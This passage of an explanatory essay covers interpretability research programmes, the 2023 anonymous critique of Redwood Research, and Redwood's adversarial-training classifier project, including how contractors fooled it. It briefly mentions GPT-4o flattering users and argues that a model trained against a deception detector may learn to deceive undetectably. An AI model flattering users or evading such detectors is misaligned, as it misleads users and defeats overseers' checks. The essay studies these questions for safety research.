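Apollo Research's interpretability staff responded to the limits of autoencoders by splitting a model's weights into parts instead of its activations. Apollo Research (2024) presented those limits as a reason to change the method, not to end the programme. Apollo's later decision to concentrate on behavioural tests may therefore have had more to do with funding and focus than with any experiment.

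Lucius Bushnaq, one of the team's leaders, explained his doubts about autoencoders in a comment on the 2023 dialogue. He imagined a model that draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness, size and length of tail. An autoencoder trained on its activations might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each animal appears in only a few drawings. But the part of the model that does the drawing has no variable for "giraffe". It uses only the fifty variables, and would draw a unicorn if someone set them to the right values. The autoencoder's features would describe the drawings correctly but misrepresent how the model produces them.

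Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought the argument was weaker for language models, which do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time, so most of their variables are unused on any given text. An autoencoder might then find the real variables for each task. Neither of them saw the problem as a reason to give up.

An individual researcher responded in the opposite way in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. The researcher wanted to know what powerful models believe and what goals they have, and was disappointed with progress. Learning how a model stores one fact or does modular addition was interesting only if it helped to answer such questions. A better method of splitting weights wouldn't satisfy someone with this aim unless it also helped to answer them.

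### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying a model from the outside to fixing a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals only a little, so the programmer may keep a false assumption for a long time. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models, so a safety technique that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Developers who understand why a technique works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail.

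Gao thinks the field can measure its progress, and he recommends causal scrubbing or a successor as one measure. Redwood's circuit for indirect objects had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team has found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. These circuits passed a stricter version of mean ablation, which uses averages over all kinds of training text instead of only sentences from the task. But his team trained new models specifically to have simple circuits. He guesses the technique can be extended to existing models, and he hopes to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

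Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) as a reply to sceptics for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists haven't given up, he says, so AI researchers shouldn't either. Greenblatt draws the opposite lesson from biology, where many things are still hard to understand after much more research. Potts also points out that neural networks were once considered a dead end.

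Potts says he still has no example of advanced interpretability solving a safety problem like the one OpenAI had in 2025, when GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively. People noticed the flattery from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through further training and changes to the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. He advises the field to look for uses beyond AI safety.

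Amodei lists several uses for interpretability in his 2025 essay. Some laws require an explanation for a decision, which rules out models whose decisions can't be explained. AI can predict the structure of proteins and DNA without giving biologists insight into the patterns it uses, and interpretability could help extract those patterns. It might even help people judge whether an AI system is sentient. An explanation could be valuable for these purposes without covering 99% of a model.

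Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* (2025) expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools to make advanced AI understandable before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire sells interpretability and needs customers and investors to believe this. Gao was also defending his own team's research. Their financial and professional interests are at least as strong as Redwood's interest in having been right to leave.

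### Completeness, time and partial understanding

Gao and Greenblatt agree that current explanations are very incomplete. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone can devise. He concludes that there is plenty of room to improve, and wants the field to reward rigour so that researchers will use measures that make their results look worse. Greenblatt reads low scores as evidence that success is far off. A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold. The commenter added that if the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, it is hard to see what still makes it ambitious.

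The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives special weight to research that could help within two to five years, in case human-level AI arrives that soon. One supporter of ambitious interpretability would call a research agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Two people could therefore agree about what an agenda has achieved and still disagree about whether to fund it. Faster AI progress shortens the time available for research but could also provide more AI labour for it.

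Partial understanding already helps in some cases. Anthropic needed very little understanding to expose Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with improving the design of a different type of language model, even though Redwood found the standard account of those heads seriously incomplete. Greenblatt accepts that shallow evidence has been enough in exercises where researchers search for planted behaviour. He sees this as a reason to doubt that detailed explanations are worth the effort, because simpler tools would plausibly have worked in the same cases.

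Supporters of full understanding reply that shallow tools may stop working when developers rely on them. If a developer trains a model until a detector no longer reports deception, the model may have learned to deceive in ways the detector can't recognise. Using the detector only to choose between finished models slows this down but doesn't prevent it. A deeper explanation might show why the deception arose and let the developer correct the cause. The supporter who made this argument thought deeper explanations may also be harder to fool, but only if researchers can produce them in time.

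## Outside reviews of Redwood and its peers

In March 2023, about three months after Shlegeris began to doubt mechanistic interpretability, two anonymous reviewers published a long critique of Redwood. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, from which Redwood recruited almost all its staff. They wanted to examine organisations that received more than $10 million a year in funding but little outside evaluation.

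The reviewers read Redwood's published research and talked to current and former staff and to people who used its office. Some people who checked their draft had also seen unpublished research. Redwood saw the draft and sent corrections. The reviewers and their helpers spent at least 50 hours on the critique. They don't list Redwood's accounts or internal research records among their sources, and they kept many conversations confidential. Sometimes the reviewers were the source themselves but couldn't say so without revealing their identities.

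The reviewers stayed anonymous because they thought that signing the critique would hurt them professionally. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a response to the critique, objected that people accused of poor research or bad character should be able to face their accuser. The reviewers later named other organisations that could have used more funding, including FAR.AI, and their anonymity kept readers from checking whether either reviewer had ties to them. The reviewers warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased. They used the account name Omega, and a reader replied to them in *Omega's Shortform*, disagreeing quite strongly with the critique but wanting more people to scrutinise such organisations.

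### Staff, publications and results

The reviewers thought many of Redwood's problems came from a lack of senior machine learning researchers. Its most experienced researcher in the field had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate. They blamed this inexperience for at least two disruptive changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs.

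Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time, replied that Shlegeris was as good as a research scientist at a top university, though weaker at experimental work than at conceptual work. Some of the critique's contributors then revised their opinion of him. Neel Nanda thought a doctorate was only a fair indicator of skill and would rate four years at a leading lab well above it. Another commenter pointed out that every alignment organisation was short of senior researchers, so Redwood could do little with the advice to hire some. But a funder could use the criticism when deciding how much money to give an inexperienced team.

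The reviewers estimated that writing up a project for publication takes only 10–20% of the total effort. They understood that Redwood did much of its research to choose its own next steps, but argued that other groups could use the results for the same purpose. Those who had seen unpublished work thought it was generally worse than the published work. If so, outsiders weren't missing much, but they can't check this themselves.

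The critique also included unverified complaints from unnamed people about burnout, abrupt dismissals and an unwelcoming atmosphere at Redwood and its shared office. Redwood disputed the claim that its leaders didn't see work culture as a priority, though its chief executive, Nate Thomas, said he felt bad that growing too fast had contributed to some staff having an unexpectedly bad experience.

Thomas called this rapid growth Redwood's most important error. He had worried that waiting for a clear research plan would slow learning, and he now thought he had been wrong. He also wanted Redwood to produce more research. The reviewers had been most impressed by the indirect object circuit, but he disagreed, as Redwood considered causal scrubbing substantially more important. Other researchers have since made more use of the circuit, while causal scrubbing had more influence on Redwood's own decision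 to stop.

### What a researcher cost

The reviewers judged Redwood's output underwhelming for the money and compared it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. By their estimate, Redwood spent about $6.6 million a year on its own research and operations, after setting aside a third of its main grant for the Constellation office. It had about 10 researchers at the time. CHAI received about $3 million a year and had 24 research staff. That is $660,000 per researcher at Redwood and $125,000 at CHAI.

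The critique states that Redwood had 3.5 times CHAI's funding but not 3.5 times its output. That ratio appears to include the office money, since $10.7 million divided by $3 million is about 3.6. Without the office, the ratio is 2.2. The cost per researcher is also sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Redwood | CHAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all research staff | $660,000 | $125,000 | 5.3 |
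| Assign all CHAI's money to the half of its staff who study catastrophic risk | $660,000 | $250,000 | 2.6 |
| Also spread Redwood's grant over the 18 months it was meant to last | $476,000 | $250,000 | 1.9 |
| Use Redwood's estimated 2022 spending and its peak of 15 researchers instead | $567,000 | $250,000 | 2.3 |

The lower ratios understate Redwood's relative cost, because the other half of CHAI's staff must have cost something. Redwood was still more expensive under every assumption.

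Much of the difference comes from whom the two organisations employed. Most of CHAI's researchers were graduate students or recent PhDs, and the $40,000 to $50,000 that the reviewers gave as academic pay is a doctoral student's stipend. Redwood paid engineers three to five times as much. A university may also pay for professors, buildings and administration that don't appear in a research group's grants, while Redwood had to cover such costs itself. Redwood's budget also included training programmes as well as research. The ratio is a poor measure of waste, but it shows that a funder could support more people at a university for the same money.

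It also doesn't measure results, so the reviewers compared Redwood's best paper with two from elsewhere, one mainly by two independent researchers and the other by two doctoral students. They acknowledged that they had chosen these from among the best academic and independent research, but thought this fair because they had also chosen Redwood's best. However, the pool of students and independent researchers is much larger than Redwood. Many of them produce nothing as good, and a funder who wants two such papers has to pay for the unsuccessful projects too. Nanda, who had led one of the comparison papers, called the reviewers' argument poor and somewhat unfair.

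The reviewers also estimated that Redwood could have produced at least the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years, compared with the $14 million they counted as spending on its own operations. They attributed 25–30% of its spending to expanding projects such as REMIX before it had a research plan it was confident in. They didn't publish the calculation behind either figure. Thomas replied that most of Redwood's expected value came from the possibility that it would produce more research per dollar than before. Redwood later finished its first paper on AI control quickly, which gave some support to this hope, but the paper wasn't interpretability research.

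The reviewers also suggested other uses for the money, such as one-year grants of $100,000 each to 20 early-career interpretability researchers, renewable for those who did well. This would have cost $2 million and tested many ideas at once. Nanda replied that Open Philanthropy was limited by the time it had to assess grants, not by money, so closing Redwood wouldn't have led to these other grants. Steinhardt pointed out that Redwood had also taken up Open Philanthropy's time.

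### Ties to the main funder

In October 2021, Redwood Research listed three board members: Thomas, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. According to the critique, two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and a board member was married to a different grantmaker there. Many Open Philanthropy employees also worked in the office Redwood ran.

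The reviewers thought these ties might prevent Open Philanthropy from judging Redwood impartially. They also linked the ties to Redwood's reluctance to publish. An organisation whose main funder already knows its plans and unpublished results has less reason to write them up for outsiders, who then can't check the funder's judgement.

One commenter defended the board seat as normal and responsible, since it lets a funder monitor how an organisation uses its money. Investors in FTX had been criticised for not having one. This defence doesn't apply to marriages and other personal relationships, which give a grantmaker a private interest but no formal duty of oversight. Another commenter asked whether the grantmakers concerned could have influenced the decision, and whether the relationships existed when it was made. The critique doesn't answer either question, so it shows that there were conflicts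 of interest but not that they changed a grant.

Thomas's reply is the best evidence of how the relationship worked. He recalled that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had warned him several times about growing too fast. Redwood therefore got good advice from being close to its funder but didn't follow it, and Open Philanthropy remained its main source of money.

### The robust classifier

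The reviewers' main example of a predictable failure was Redwood's first project, the robust classifier. In September 2021, Redwood said it aimed to modify a language model so that it would never continue a story by describing an injury. The injuries stood in for the catastrophic actions a future AI must never take. Redwood also wanted people to prefer the filtered text to the unfiltered text about half the time, to rule out a model that was safe only because it wrote badly. It hadn't decided how reliably the model had to avoid describing injuries, but wanted a standard high enough to require something new.

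The system had two parts. One model suggested a sentence to continue the story, and a classifier scored how likely the sentence was to involve an injury. If the score was too high, the system rejected the sentence and tried another. Redwood improved the classifier by adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that fool a model and developers add these to its training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe three rounds:

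- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, almost half of which described injuries.
- GPT-3 reworded such examples to produce 12,514 more.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

Redwood then timed contractors trying to fool the classifier. After adversarial training, the time per success rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

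Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 involved an injury, and the classifier missed two of them both before and after the training. With only two errors, the test couldn't have detected a modest improvement. The error rate was low because the threshold was very strict. The final classifier rejected anything that scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of harmless snippets, but readers still liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

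Redwood's announcement in May 2022 presented the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive AI substantially less likely. One reader asked whether the work had succeeded at all, since it had doubled an attacker's effort and the reader had hoped for a many-fold increase. A member of the team agreed there was a long way to go, but guessed that someone without tools would need at least several hours to find a clear failure.

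In September 2022, Redwood Research said the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. Thomas had spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of involving an injury. The classifier had also failed to learn from the adversarial examples. Without the strict threshold, it would have labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of these examples harmless, though most such examples described injuries.

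Redwood blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to get the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to an earlier killing, instead of obvious ones. It had updated the classifier only once while they were using the tool, which let them repeat the same tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of these attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere. The task was also a poor stand-in for the danger Redwood had in mind. A small classifier can miss an injury because it misunderstands the sentence, whereas a model that hacks into a data centre has to be very capable. Because of these flaws, Redwood didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training couldn't work.

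### Was the failure predictable?

The anonymous reviewers called the result "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make classifiers robust. On a standard image test, the best systems still got fewer than half the answers right after an attacker made barely visible changes to the images. Redwood had set a harder problem by allowing any change. The reviewers thought a better search of the literature could have saved a lot of time and money.

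Steinhardt replied that this way of judging would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on, because someone can always explain after a failure why it was obvious. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects, and if those had failed, they could have explained why that was obvious too. He agreed that most machine learning researchers would have called Redwood's goal infeasible, but didn't think this was a reason to avoid it.

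He thought the fault lay in execution. Redwood had tried to defend against unlimited changes while also using a definition of injury that only people could apply. It should have started with a simple definition that a computer could check. Redwood moved to simpler tasks after the paper, with Steinhardt as an adviser, but took several months to stop when one or two should have been enough. For a few weeks the team was stuck on what turned out to be a version of a known problem. Thomas said Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts at the start, but Steinhardt accepted that unfamiliarity with the literature caused some of the delay.

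The reviewers then said they hadn't meant to criticise the choice of problem either. The remaining dispute was about how much background reading a team should do first. The reviewers thought more reading might have led to a new approach, but accepted that it might also lead researchers to dismiss good ideas too early.

Steinhardt's objection is strongest against judgments made only after a project has failed. It is weaker here because Redwood published its aim a year before its correction, so readers could compare the result with the original target and see how long Redwood took to notice the problem. Steinhardt had advised on the later work, so he wasn't a detached judge, but his criticisms of it were specific and partly reflected on him.

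His distinction between choosing research and carrying it out applies less well to interpretability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt later criticised Redwood for both, saying that it had managed the research badly and probably shouldn't have entered the field. Outsiders could have identified slow projects in 2023, but they had no better way than Redwood to know whether neural networks divide into understandable parts.

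The same reviewers criticised Conjecture, the London company that had done early work on sparse autoencoders. They found its research too exploratory, with unclear hypotheses and little experimental evidence. When readers defended it as a bet on rare large successes, the reviewers answered that $10 million pays for 33 years of one person's work at $300,000 a year, and that this should be enough to produce a success or an informative failure. Conjecture's interim 2022 report on autoencoders anticipated a method that much of the field later adopted. This supports Steinhardt's warning about early verdicts, although the method's popularity does not show that it is right.

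### The charge of insularity

In *EIS V*, published in February 2023, Stephen Casper criticised interpretability researchers motivated by AI safety more broadly. He thought they worked in a few closely connected places, read too little outside research and sometimes repeated it under new names. He had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading. When he and colleagues surveyed research on the insides of neural networks, only 4 of the survey's 21 subsections relied substantially on work from this community, and only one was about circuits.

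Casper's most detailed example was the polysemantic neuron. Since at least 2012, other researchers had studied "entangled" representations, in which a network mixes several properties. A 2016 paper on word meanings had used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition". Safety researchers developed their own literature on the same problem and at first barely cited the older one. He also thought that a method for detecting when a model says something false was a kind of probing under a new name.

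He was kinder to Redwood, calling causal scrubbing an exciting way to check an explanation. But he thought finding the explanation was the harder step, and compared it to program synthesis, the problem of getting a computer to write a program that produces given results. Known methods for this work badly on large problems. Interpretability researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing behaviours that a person could explain with a short program.

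He also warned against finding explanations by deleting whatever a network doesn't need for a task. Other researchers had shown that deleting weights from a randomly initialised network can leave one that performs a task well. The part that remains can do the task, but it may not have been doing it in the original network. The same doubt applies to any circuit that researchers test only in isolation.

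Some readers thought Casper had overstated his case. One said it was far from obvious that interpretability required program synthesis. The same reader said toy problems had often led to useful theories in other sciences. Casper accepted the point about other sciences but saw no clear trend towards practical tools after six years of circuit research. Another reader thought describing an old problem in new terms could be valuable. A third supported Casper's criticism with the example of causal abstraction, which Redwood had forgotten to cite.

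Most of Casper's examples of repeated work came from people at frontier labs or universities, so his criticism isn't specific to independent organisations. But small nonprofits may be more likely to repeat earlier work, because a doctoral student usually has to survey previous research and face examiners, whereas a nonprofit can publish on a forum its own community reads.

Contact between the groups has grown since 2023. Casper and Atticus Geiger, a leading researcher on causal abstraction, co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems with Sharkey and other researchers from nonprofits, universities and labs. They published it that September in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an academic journal with open peer review. Goodfire and Anthropic also invited academics to a joint meeting on the next five years of interpretability. Potts, who wrote a discussion paper for the meeting, reported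 that people in the field were still used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

Research practice has changed too. Google DeepMind's team and researchers at MIT compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes, the kind of test against older methods that Casper had wanted. In later parts of *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, Casper turned to practical value, including whether mechanistic interpretability is about to become useful in practice. Shared papers and meetings make repetition less likely, but nobody has measured how much remains.

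### How funders assess applicants

Redwood had almost no track record when it received its first large grant from Open Philanthropy in 2021, so its founders' reputation mattered a great deal. Three well-known people publicly endorsed it around its launch. Christiano, who sat on its board, expected it to increase the amount of useful alignment research. Cotra, who worked for its main funder, praised its software engineering. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had neither connection and praised its competence.

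Established organisations can offer results instead, but someone still has to find the time to assess them. Steinhardt complained that Open Philanthropy had overlooked several excellent academics, and suspected a bias against universities. A grantmaker there replied that nobody had rejected his suggestions. The grantmaker had been busy with organisations that lost money when FTX collapsed, and planned to contact several of the academics and consider the case for each grant. This process, in which one person investigates other people's recommendations, was much like the one Hazell describes at Coefficient Giving.

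The Survival and Flourishing Fund draws on the judgement of more people. According to its published accounts of past grant rounds, several recommenders study the applications and state how valuable each additional sum would be to each applicant. They discuss their assessments and can revise them. The donors decide how much weight to give each recommender, and software uses the weights and valuations to simulate how the money would be divided. The donors can then adjust the result.

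In a hypothetical case, a recommender might rate the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar and the next $100,000 at 4, while rating the first $100,000 for group B at 6. With $200,000 to distribute, the software would give each group $100,000, since B's first grant is rated higher than A's second. The fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all of them mildly like. This gives unusual research a better chance than a simple average would. Because the field is small, many recommenders know the applicants and so are not independent of them.

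Funders also look for outside opinions. In 2023, Manifund asked Redwood's anonymous reviewers what they thought of Apollo Research, which had applied to it for money. Apollo, which had $10 million and a handful of public papers, was apparently hard enough to assess that Manifund sought advice from people whose names it may not have known.

### Independent evaluation in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an evaluation of an interpretability programme by a named, independent evaluator with access to the programme's budget, staff and unpublished results. The 2023 critique covered all of Redwood's work and was written without such access. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues assesses the field's methods, but many of its authors work on those methods. Benchmarks such as *MIB* can show which method finds a circuit best, but not whether the organisation that developed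 it used its money well.

An evaluation ten times as long as the 50-hour critique would take one person about three months and cost little compared with a grant of several million dollars. A funder could require an organisation to record its aims and expected results before a project starts, as Redwood did informally for the classifier, and to give the evaluator access to its unpublished projects. Goodfire and Transluce now help to assess OpenAI from inside the company, but no outsider seems to have examined their own interpretability research in comparable depth.
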